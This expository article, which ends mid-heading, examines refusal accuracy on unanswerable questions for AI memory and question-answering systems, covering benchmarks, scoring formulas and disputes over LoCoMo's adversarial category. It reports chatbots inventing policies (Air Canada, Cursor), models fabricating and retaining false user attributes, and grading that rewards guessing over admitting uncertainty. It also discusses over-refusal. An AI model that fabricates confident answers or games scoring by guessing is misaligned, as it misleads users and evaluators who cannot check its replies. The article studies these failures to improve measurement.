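# Refusal accuracy on unanswerable questions as a measure of trust in AI memory and question-answering systems

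## What refusal accuracy measures and where the test questions come from

Refusal accuracy is a score for AI systems that answer questions from a fixed record, such as a company's documents or a user's past conversations with an assistant. When someone asks about something the record does not contain, the system can decline because the evidence is missing, or it can fabricate, which means giving a definite answer that nothing in the record supports. Refusal accuracy is the share of these unanswerable questions that the system declines to answer. The score excludes refusals made for safety reasons. Many papers call declining for lack of evidence "abstention".

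The score has become a point of dispute for memory systems in particular, which store past conversations, or facts drawn from them, and retrieve some of them to help a language model answer. Someone who asks an assistant what they told it last March can seldom check the reply without rereading that month's conversations, so they may mistake an invented answer for a remembered one. Some researchers would therefore give refusal more weight than finding the right passage. Others leave unanswerable questions out of their comparisons, or want a single score that covers both answers and refusals.

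### How a memory system answers, and where a fabrication gets in

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for chat assistants with memory, divides the work of a memory system into indexing, retrieval and reading. During indexing, the system stores each past session as one or more items. An item may be the whole session, a single exchange, a summary or one extracted fact, and it has a key that the system can search by. During retrieval, the system turns the question into a search query and collects the *k* items that match best. Many systems match with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. During reading, a language model receives the question and the *k* items and writes the answer.

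Most memory systems decide what to keep before any question is asked. Yin, Tang and Wu (2026) point out in *DeferMem* that this may discard or blur details that a later question depends on. If a summary mentions a charity race but not the runner, the language model has to guess who ran. Wu and colleagues found such losses in two commercial products in August 2024. Annotators chatted with each product over three to six short sessions, then asked it questions in a new one. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on, and Coze, a platform for building chatbots, often failed to record what the user had mentioned only indirectly. With both products running on GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 58% of the questions correctly and Coze 33%, compared with 92% for GPT-4o when given the complete history. These percentages don't separate fabrications from other failures, but they do show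 how much information can be lost before the model begins to answer.

Retrieval adds another hazard, because a search for the *k* best matches returns *k* items whether or not any of them contains the answer. Unless the designers have added a cut-off, the language model receives the nearest material in the store even when the question is unanswerable, and that material can look a lot like an answer. Yin and colleagues note that even when retrieval succeeds, the items tend to be coarse and noisy, and the model has to pick the evidence out of them.

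Even when Wu and colleagues supplied only the sessions that held the evidence, a poor choice of format and instructions cost GPT-4o up to ten percentage points of accuracy. For a question with no answer in the record, accuracy depends mostly on the reading stage, because no stored item is the right one to retrieve. The model has to notice that the retrieved passages do not settle the question, however close they are to the topic.

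### The five outcomes

On a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, each response falls into one of five categories. The last column of the table gives counts for an invented system on a test with 1,540 answerable and 446 unanswerable questions.

| Question | Response | Outcome | Symbol | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | Correct answer | A | 1,100 |
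| Answerable | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | B | 240 |
| Answerable | Refusal | Over-refusal | C | 200 |
| Unanswerable | Refusal | Correct refusal | D | 300 |
| Unanswerable | Definite answer | Fabrication | E | 146 |

The basic scores are ratios of these cells:

- Answer accuracy is A / (A + B + C), the share of answerable questions with a correct answer. In the example it is 1,100 of 1,540, or 71%.
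- The over-refusal rate is C / (A + B + C), the share of answerable questions that the system declines: 200 of 1,540, or 13%.
- Refusal accuracy is D / (D + E), the share of unanswerable questions that the system declines: 300 of 446, or 67%. Some papers call it refusal recall.
- Refusal precision is D / (C + D), the share of all refusals that fall on unanswerable questions: 300 of 500, or 60%.

Refusal accuracy uses only the last two rows of the table. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100% on refusal accuracy and zero on answer accuracy. The ratio also ignores wrong answers to answerable questions (cell B), which may be just as invented as those in cell E. A system with perfect refusal accuracy can therefore still make things up when a question has an answer.

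Refusal precision has a different weakness because it depends on the proportion of unanswerable questions in the test. If the invented system still declined 67% of unanswerable questions and 13% of answerable ones, but took a test with 470 answerable questions and 30 unanswerable ones, it would produce about 20 correct refusals and 61 over-refusals. Its refusal precision would fall from 60% to about 25%. Precision figures are therefore not comparable between tests with different proportions of unanswerable questions. This particular distortion does not affect refusal accuracy or the over-refusal rate.

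The table does not include retrieval accuracy, which is how often the passages that hold the answer are among those fetched. An unanswerable question has no such passage, so retrieval accuracy cannot be measured on it.

### Unanswerable from what?

The table divides questions into answerable and unanswerable, but that division depends on which text is considered. A question may be unanswerable from the full record because nobody ever mentioned the matter, or unanswerable only from the retrieved text because the system did not retrieve the relevant passage. Benchmarks for memory systems use the full record. Wu and colleagues, for instance, define abstention as recognising questions about information that the user did not mention in the interaction history. Without further qualification, "unanswerable" means unanswerable from the full record.

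A question can be answerable from the full record but not from the passages the system retrieves. Suppose a user tells an assistant in February that her sister's flight lands at six, and later asks when it lands. The system retrieves ten passages about travel but misses the one about the flight, and the language model replies that it has no record of the arrival time. Given those ten passages, this is the right reply, because any definite time would be a guess. But the scorer counts it as an over-refusal because the answer is in the full record. A developer who saw only the score might conclude that the model refuses too often and instruct it to refuse less, which would push it to guess when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer.

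Cases like this are not rare. On histories of 500 sessions, the best storage design Wu and colleagues tried reached a recall of 0.73 with five sessions fetched and 0.86 with ten, so for many questions the answering model did not receive all the evidence. (GPT-4o's accuracy slipped from 71% to 70% when ten sessions were fetched instead of five.) A tester can separate the two kinds of over-refusal by checking whether the evidence was among the fetched passages. LongMemEval includes human annotations of where each answer lies, so testers can run this check on any system that exposes its retrieval results.

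Question answering had the same ambiguity before memory systems became a separate field. For *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), annotators reviewed 800 questions labeled "unanswerable" in Natural Questions and TyDi QA. The label covered ordinary factual questions that had answers on the web and were unanswerable only because the right article had not been retrieved. It also covered questions that rested on a false premise, which better searching could not have fixed.

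### Where the test questions come from

SQuAD 2.0 established the familiar form of unanswerable questions designed to draw a wrong answer from a system. In the original SQuAD, a reading test, every paragraph contained the answer to its question, so a model could do well by picking whichever stretch of text seemed most related. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions written by crowdworkers. Each question had to fit the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible but wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph on wildlife law mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker wrote the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but a system could mistake the name of the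 Act, which appears a few words later, for the answer.

For both people and machines, roughly half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible but wrong answer. Unanswerable questions that a program had generated, by pairing old questions with other paragraphs or swapping words, were much easier to spot. The best model scored at least 15 points higher on tests built from those. Rajpurkar and colleagues also checked 100 of the human-written questions by hand and found that 7 did have an answer. A system that answered those 7 correctly would have lost marks, and such labeling errors limit how finely any refusal score can rank good systems.

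In SQuAD 2.0, the record is a single paragraph and the model receives all of it, so any question that is unanswerable from the retrieved text is also unanswerable from the record. In benchmarks for memory systems, the record is long and most systems read only a selection from it, so a question can be answerable from the record but not from the text the system retrieved.

Many papers on memory systems report results on LoCoMo, which Adyasha Maharana and colleagues published in 2024. Each record is a long chat between two named people that runs over many sessions. Language models wrote the chats and human editors revised them. The system under test reads a chat it took no part in, then answers questions about it. Since both speakers talk about their own lives, the system has to keep track of who said and did what.

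The name LoCoMo is used for two datasets of different sizes. The first version of the paper describes 50 conversations. In *Evaluation Benchmark Details*, praeclarumjj3 (2024) asked on the project's GitHub page for the missing question-answer pairs. Maharana eventually replied that the team had released an annotated file with only the longest conversations from the original 50. That file, locomo10, holds ten conversations, and *MemORAI* (2026) uses the name LoCoMo-10 to make this clear. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) still describes 50 conversations with roughly 200 questions each, although the ten-conversation file is the one with about 200 questions per conversation. Question counts for LoCoMo normally refer to the ten-conversation file.

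Those ten conversations average 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, according to *AMA* (2026), which also breaks down the answerable questions:

- 841 are single-hop, with the answer in one place.
- 282 are multi-hop and require the system to combine several passages.
- 321 are temporal and turn on dates or the order of events.
- 96 are open-domain and call for general knowledge on top of the conversation.

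The first four categories total 1,540 questions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reports the same total after removing the fifth category from the full file of 1,986. The fifth category therefore contains 446 questions, just over 22% of the file, which are called adversarial. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) describes them as questions without an answer in the given data and suggests that they may offer some insight into how trustworthy a system is.

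The *LoCoMo* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit that runs benchmarks, shows one full record from the file. The question is when Caroline went to an LGBTQ support group. The record gives the answer, 7 May 2023, and the location of the evidence, the third turn of the first session. It also has a field called "adversarial_answer", which is empty because this question is temporal. For adversarial questions, that field holds the tempting wrong answer.

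A common way to tempt a system to answer is to credit one speaker's act to the other. In the same conversation, Melanie runs a charity race for mental health, and *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) reproduces an answerable question about it: "What did the charity race raise awareness for?" Adding a name makes the question adversarial, as in this made-up example: "What did Caroline's charity race raise awareness for?" A search on those words would very probably return the passages about Melanie's race, which would contain "mental health." The runner's name is the only clue that the question has no answer, so a system whose store no longer recorded who ran the race could not catch the error.

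LongMemEval, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses conversations between a user and an assistant. Each of its 500 questions has its own chat history, whereas in LoCoMo about 200 questions share one conversation. Human experts wrote the questions and split each answer into statements of evidence. A language model then generated chats in which a simulated user reveals this evidence indirectly, for example by asking for help with car insurance rather than saying they bought a car. Human editors revised these chats, which were then placed among unrelated ones. The histories are about 115,000 tokens per question in the shorter standard setting and about 1.5 million in the longer one.

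Of the 500 questions, 30 test abstention. Wu and colleagues made these by altering questions of the other types to include a false premise. Because there are only 30, each one changes refusal accuracy by more than three percentage points. They make up 6% of the test, compared with 22% of LoCoMo and nearly half of the test portion of SQuAD 2.0. A program that refused every question would get those percentages as its overall scores.

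One of the 30 questions is "How long have I been living in my current apartment in Shinjuku?" The user in the record lives in an apartment in Harajuku, another district of Tokyo, and never mentions living in Shinjuku. The question changes only the place. The expected response is that the information is not sufficient, since the user mentioned living in Harajuku, not Shinjuku.

Vectorize, a company that makes memory software, publishes responses to individual LongMemEval questions, and some are hard to classify as refusals or fabrications. In response to a question that assumed the user lived in Shinjuku, the system said that the user lives in Harajuku, not Shinjuku, moved there in March 2023 and had been there for about seven months. In another case, the user asked how many engineers they led when they started as "Software Engineer Manager", a job that appears nowhere in the record. The system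 answered that they led five engineers as Senior Software Engineer, using the correct job title without mentioning the change. Vectorize marks both responses as wrong. Neither is a refusal, but the first explicitly tells the user that the premise is false, which is most of what the expected response would have done.

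## The case for valuing refusal above retrieval accuracy

People who value refusal above retrieval accuracy start from the fact that a refusal lets the user know information is missing, while a fabricated answer does not. Someone who hears that an assistant has no record of a dentist's appointment can look in a calendar, call the dentist or rephrase the question. An invented appointment reads exactly like a real one, and the user is poorly placed to spot the error because they asked after they had forgotten. They may then act on the false answer, which can do more harm than going without one.

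Outsiders can check a chatbot's answers about public facts, but not its answers about one person's private conversations with it. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and compared the replies to 22 of the questions with its own reference answers. Many replies were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, which matters when the question is about someone's rights or benefits.

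### What invented policies have cost

In the best-known case of a deployed assistant inventing a policy, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already traveled. Its reply linked to the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused the reduced fare. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

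Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had a similar failure in April 2025. A bug was logging some customers out when they moved between computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and an AI agent signing as "Sam" replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. Cursor had no such policy. The reply spread on Reddit, and several customers said they were canceling. Michael Truell, one of the founders, apologized on Hacker News, refunded the customer and promised to label AI-written support replies.

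The two failures belong in different rows of the table of outcomes. Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer to an answerable question, since the right answer was on the airline's website, so refusal accuracy would not have counted the error. Cursor's agent faced a question much closer to unanswerable, because no written policy explained the logouts. In both cases the error was discovered because the customer could eventually check the reply against a published page or with a member of staff. Someone who asks about their own past conversations usually has no such source to check.

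A fabrication can also enter the record itself. *New sources of inaccuracy* describes how OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper inserted invented content into transcripts of medical conversations. A memory system that stored such a transcript could later retrieve the invented content as evidence.

### False memories that stay in the store

Language models can add invented details to a user's profile. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave each of 12 models three facts about an invented user and asked it to do something personal for them, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing their apartment. A separate model then judged every claim about the user. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims went beyond what the three facts supported. (A human annotator who marked 400 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with them on this point 95% of the time.)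 The tasks account for some of this, since a request to describe an apartment that nobody has mentioned invites invention. The rate was 58% for apartments and 27% for gifts. When Sun and colleagues asked the models only to list what they could infer and give the evidence, the judge faulted fewer than 5% of the inferences.

A smaller experiment tested what happens when models store such inferences in memory. Each model talked with a simulated user for eight rounds and updated a stored profile after each one. In 9 of the 12 models, the number of inferred attributes grew nearly linearly, by roughly 5 to 15 a round. GPT-5.5 went from about 18 attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth. The five models that accumulated attributes fastest dropped only 0.4% to 5% of them from one round to the next. Sun and colleagues found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because the user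 had contradicted it. GPT-5.5 noted an "urban professional lifestyle" in round two and kept it after the user described, in round seven, visiting a big city for the first time.

The experiment used only two personas and prompted the models to retain earlier attributes, so the growth is not surprising. The differences between models are more informative, because all of them had the same prompt and two still discarded 70% to 82% of their attributes between rounds. The counts also include sensible inferences, so not all of the 125 inferred attributes are fabrications. Still, the failure to withdraw a contradicted inference is worrying for anyone who plans to store a model's conclusions about a user for years.

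A fabrication also does more harm if the system stores it than if the user sees it once and ignores it, because a stored fabrication can spoil every later answer that draws on it. Even a cautious reading model may not prevent this. Suppose the profile includes "lives in a modern apartment", which the user never mentioned, and the user asks what they have said about their home. The search finds the entry, and the model answers from what looks like good evidence. A benchmark that checks answers against the full record would correctly count this one as a fabrication, but instructing the model to refuse when the retrieved passages don't contain an answer would not have prevented it. Sun and colleagues recommend labeling each stored item as stated by the user, inferred from identified evidence or generated without evidence, so that a system can treat the unsupported ones as guesses.

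### When an answer is worth the risk

To compare the two kinds of failure, suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. The penalty *k* is the number of correct answers needed to make up for one wrong one. If the system has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *k*) − *k*.

Refusing scores 0, so answering pays only when

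*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 1, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with *k* = 3 and 90% with *k* = 9. A low *k* is suitable for an assistant that recalls which film a friend recommended, because the worst result of a mistake is that the user watches a film they don't enjoy. An assistant that recalls when the user last took a medicine needs a very high *k*.

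Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. Recent papers use it with different scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − *t* points for a correct answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. With *t* = 0.85, a correct answer gains 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 85% likely to be right. The paper also cautions that the scoring gives a model a reason to refuse when it is unsure but does not ensure that it can tell how likely it is to be right. This limitation applies to every version of the rule.

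For a memory system, *p* is the probability that the record contains the answer multiplied by the probability that, if it does, the system finds and reads it correctly. If these are 60% and 90%, *p* is 54%, and a system with *k* = 3 should refuse. On an unanswerable question, *p* is zero, so refusing is better for any *k* above zero. Scoring a refusal as zero is a simplification, because a user whose record did contain the answer loses something when the system refuses.

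### Two systems on the same test

Two hypothetical systems take a test with the same question counts as LoCoMo, 1,540 answerable and 446 unanswerable. System A answers 80% of the answerable questions correctly and 20% incorrectly, and it fabricates answers to 90% of the unanswerable ones. System B answers 70% of the answerable questions correctly and 10% incorrectly, and it refuses the other 20%. It also refuses 90% of the unanswerable questions.

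| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,232 | 1,078 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 308 | 154 |
| Fabrications on unanswerable questions | 401 | 45 |
| All wrong answers | 709 | 199 |
| Refusals | 45 | 709 |

A gives 154 more right answers than B, but also 510 more wrong ones. B, the more cautious system, therefore scores higher when *k* is above 154/510, or about 0.30. This means B is better even if a wrong answer does only a third as much harm as a right answer does good.

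Without the unanswerable questions, A has 154 more right answers and 154 more wrong ones, so B scores higher only if *k* is above 1. With LongMemEval's mix of 30 unanswerable questions in 500, that threshold falls to about 0.66. The case for B therefore depends partly on how often people ask an assistant about things they never told it.

Better retrieval would help A only on answerable questions. Even if A searched and read perfectly, and so answered all 1,540 of them correctly, it would still fabricate answers to 401 unanswerable ones, because no passage exists for the search to find. The last column of this table shows its scores.

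| Penalty *k* | System A | System B | System A with every answerable question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,232 | 1,078 | 1,540 |
| 1 | 523 | 879 | 1,139 |
| 3 | −895 | 481 | 337 |
| 9 | −5,149 | −713 | −2,069 |

Once *k* passes about 2.3, B beats even this perfected version of A, although B fails to answer 30% of the answerable questions correctly. This is the clearest sense in which refusal can matter more than retrieval. At *k* = 2 the perfected A still wins, so anyone defending the ranking has to say how harmful a wrong answer is.

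In the bottom row, where *k* = 9, a program that refused every question would score zero and beat all three programs, including B. B's definite answers are right 84% of the time, short of the 90% this penalty requires. This suggests B isn't ready for a task with stakes that high, and a user might do better with a plain search of their old conversations.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

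Models still give wrong answers despite the harm these do, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of the four of whom worked at OpenAI, blame the way the field scores its tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which amounts to setting *k* at zero. Whatever information a model has, some definite answer has at least a small chance of being right, while a refusal is certain to score nothing, so the policy with the highest expected score never refuses.

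If two models differ only in that one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses, the guesser scores higher on every such test. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, even though they also work to reduce hallucinations (plausible falsehoods).

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a correct answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts *k* points, the newer model scores higher once *k* exceeds about 0.04.

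Kalai and colleagues checked how ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (programming tasks), score "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The scale's wording suggests that "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points as an unhelpful reply, while a fair reply with some hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

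None of the ten covers memory of past conversations. LongMemEval and the full LoCoMo give credit for refusing an unanswerable question, and under that scoring System B beats System A by 1,479 to 1,277, even without a penalty for wrong answers. But when researchers drop LoCoMo's adversarial questions, as *LycheeMemory V2* does, every refusal scores zero again and System A leads by 1,232 to 1,078.

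Even a test that includes unanswerable questions still rewards some guessing. A refusal earns a point if the question is unanswerable, and a guess earns a point if it is right. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score whenever the guess is more likely to be right than the question is to be unanswerable. If a system estimates a 30% chance that its guess is right and a 25% chance that the question is unanswerable, it should guess to maximize its score, even though it estimates a 70% chance of being wrong.

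Kalai and colleagues also trace hallucinations to an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the model's error rate on arbitrary facts at this stage will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The theorem applies to facts absorbed in training, not to conversations that a memory system fetches from a store. Their argument about marking applies to both, since they point out that a system with a search tool still gains by guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

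Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. A benchmark would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula, *t*/(1 − *t*), gives 3.) Earlier researchers had also penalized errors, but mostly without telling the model, and in specialized hallucination tests that had little influence. Kalai and colleagues want the instruction in mainstream benchmarks. A model could then guess when the scoring rewards guessing and abstain when it does not, and testers could check this by varying the threshold.

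*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment that added a simple safeguard to four leading models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered twice and refused if its two answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so the model would have looked worse on a leaderboard. When the question stated that a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one earned, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also improved the other three models' scores. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

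Kalai and colleagues concede in the same article that real users rarely state a threshold and that the harm of an error depends on the situation. A developer who adopts their scheme for a memory system still has to choose *k* for the user.

### Replies to the proposal

Some early responses questioned the paper's novelty and its terms. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* said that OpenAI might have found the answer, but noted that the idea was not new. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) noted disagreement over what counts as a hallucination. That disagreement matters less for memory systems, where the stored conversations usually show whether an answer has support.

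In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but argues that they would spoil the product for its users. Xing adds that checking whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation than guessing, so consumer companies have an incentive to prefer fast, confident replies. These commercial objections are a reason to doubt that companies will adopt the thresholds, but they do not show that users of a memory system would be better off with guesses.

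More seriously, many models do not follow the instruction. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty made refusing most questions the best policy. They did report their confidence when asked, so the researchers applied the threshold for them and kept only answers with high enough stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09, which shows that its confidence reports were useful even though it had not acted on them.

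Moon found a different failure in smaller open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of a set of short factual questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold. Moon tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and Kalai and colleagues did see leading models decline more as the threshold rose. Even so, a jump in refusals after a developer adds "say so if you don't know" to a prompt does not show that the system is weighing the risk of error.

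Some evidence suggests that models' confidence guides their refusals. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Qwen 80B, given no threshold, readily declined when its confidence fell below about 68%. When the researchers stated thresholds, the model was too cautious at very low confidence and too willing to answer at higher levels.

Training might improve the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state a confidence with each answer and averages the reward over all confidence thresholds from 0 to 1. Suppose that at threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. A model that states confidence *p* counts as answering at every threshold below *p*, so its average reward is *p* − *p*²/2 if it is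 right and −*p*²/2 if it is wrong. This encourages honesty. A model that is right half the time averages 0.045 if it claims 90% confidence and 0.125 if it states 50%, which is the most it can earn.

Training results can be fragile. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer or decline according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, which it had not seen in training, the model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%.

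The remaining option is to enforce the threshold outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did. Moon tried this too, using labeled questions to convert the model's judgments of its own answers into probabilities that those answers were right. At a threshold of 50%, with labels from the same set of questions as the test, the method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction. When the labels came from one collection of trivia questions and the test from another, it could do worse than refusing everything. A developer enforcing a threshold in a memory system would therefore need labeled questions like those its users ask about their own pasts.

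## The case for ranking systems on answerable questions alone

Many papers that compare memory systems on LoCoMo leave out its 446 adversarial questions and rank the systems on the other 1,540. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, which introduced QEMem, a system that assembles evidence for each question from an existing memory store. With Claude Opus 4.5, QEMem answered 91.4% of the 1,540 questions correctly. The best of the seven systems they compared it with reached 83.8%. They explain the omission only as "following the standard evaluation protocol".

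### How 1,540 questions became the standard

Excluding the adversarial questions goes back at least to *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), which presented the memory software of that name and left them out because "ground truth answers were unavailable". *MemoryTax* (2026) excludes them "as in Mem0's evaluation", *RecMem* (2026) cites Mem0 and two other papers as precedent, and *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) calls the exclusion "the canonical protocol". *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) uses the same 1,540 questions. *MemForest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public test scripts for Mem0 and EverMemOS, another memory system, filter out the adversarial category, so researchers who reuse those scripts exclude it by default.

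A shared set of questions makes scores comparable, and a dispute between Zep and its competitor Mem0 shows why that matters. Zep claimed 84% on LoCoMo. According to Atlan's *zep vs mem0*, Mem0 corrected this to 58.44%, alleging errors in how Zep had included the adversarial category, and Zep replied with 75.14%. On 1,540 questions, the gap between 84% and 58.44% is about 394 questions. Counting correct refusals on adversarial questions as right answers, while leaving those questions out of the total, would be enough to produce a gap of that size.

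During the dispute, Mem0's co-founder said that LoCoMo "explicitly requires evaluation only on Categories 1–4", a statement that *ATANT v1.1* (2026) quotes with approval. But LoCoMo has a scoring rule for the fifth category. According to Kyrkewood's *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), which also excludes that category from its main results, a response earns one point if it says "no information available".

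Some researchers do report results on the unanswerable questions, so Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* is wrong to state that no published LoCoMo result evaluates them. Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026), in *REMem*, tested on all 1,986 questions and called the unanswerable ones "still valid for evaluation purposes". An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, scored the 446 unanswerable questions separately and found that the ranking of two ways of storing a conversation was reversed on them. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory*, also used the full file, and their system led every category except the adversarial one.

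### The missing reference answers

*ATANT v1.1* counts 444 adversarial questions with an empty answer field and calls them "unscorable by construction". For the same reason, Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* describes the category as unusable, and *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) ignores it.

The reference-answer field is empty for nearly all of these questions because they have no answer. The two exceptions make up less than half a percent of the category. Chhikara and colleagues report that reference answers were unavailable, but in the same sentence they explain that the agent should recognize these questions as unanswerable, which is enough information to score the responses. A program that compares each response with a reference answer can't do this, but a program can check for a refusal without one. Shu and colleagues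 counted a response as a refusal if it was empty or contained the phrase they had told the system to use. An used a model judge with instructions like those for LongMemEval's abstention questions. Both methods can misjudge a response, but not because a reference answer is missing.

The empty field has caused confusion, though. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) reports totals with and without the adversarial category, because "a category is not excludable on the grounds that we lose it". But it also says that the adversarial questions are answerable, and gives "self-care is important" as one of their reference answers. This is almost certainly one of the tempting wrong answers, which LoCoMo stores in a separate field. Marking responses against that field rewards fabrications and penalizes refusals.

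*RecMem* makes the more careful complaint that the category lacks *reliable* reference answers for automated scoring. Some supposedly unanswerable questions may well have answers, as a few in SQuAD 2.0 did. But the answerable questions have errors too. Zep objects that some LoCoMo questions credit an act to the wrong speaker. This is deliberate in adversarial questions, but in any of the 1,540 answerable questions it would be a mistake, and a system that noticed it and refused to answer would lose the point.

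### Whether refusing is the memory system's job

Some memory systems only supply passages, and a developer chooses the language model and writes the prompt used to turn those passages into an answer. A refusal score may then reflect the developer's choices more than the memory system. In *Omni-SimpleMem* (2026), the score on one conversation's adversarial questions rose from 0.447 to 1.000 after a round of changes that matched the system's refusals to the phrases the scorer expected, while the score on temporal questions did not change.

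Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Locomo-Plus*, provide better evidence that refusal depends more on the model than answering does. They gave 11 language models each full LoCoMo conversation, with no memory system. Scores on the adversarial questions ranged from 12% to 73%. The same models' scores on the answerable questions, weighted by category size, ranged only from about 51% to 71%.

But Li, Guo and colleagues also kept the model fixed (GPT-4o) and changed its input. The scores below for answerable questions are again weighted by category size.

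| What GPT-4o read | Score on answerable questions | Score on adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | about 66% | 49.0% |
| Memories from Mem0 | about 65% | 30.5% |
| Memories from SeCom | about 65% | 31.8% |
| Memories from A-Mem | about 67% | 35.2% |
| Five passages from an embedding search | about 41% | 59.7% |

The adversarial score nearly doubles between Mem0 and the embedding search, although the model is the same. On answerable questions, the three memory systems did about as well as the whole conversation, so a ranking on those questions alone would suggest that they cost nothing in accuracy. On adversarial questions they scored 14 to 19 points lower. (The embedding search is hardly a model to follow, since it may have refused more often simply because it found less.)

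Researchers can compare systems' memories by giving every system the same model and prompt. *MemoryTax* uses one answer template for all its memory methods on answerable questions. Chen and colleagues used a single prompt for the 446 adversarial questions, and MemoryOS came first, ahead of the systems that had led on the 1,540 answerable questions.

Scores on answerable questions also depend on the setup. Chhikara and colleagues measured Zep at 65.99%, whereas Zep measured itself at 75.14% and blamed the difference on incorrect user settings and timestamps in the Mem0 team's test. Penfield Labs point out that each system in these comparisons has its own answering prompt and sometimes a different model. In the QEMem experiments, changing the answering model from Opus 4.5 to the smaller Haiku 4.5 lowered the rival system NEMORI's score by 4.2 points, even though its stored memories stayed the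 same. This effect is smaller than the one on refusals, but researchers deal with it by controlling the setup, and they could do the same for adversarial questions.

### The system that refuses everything

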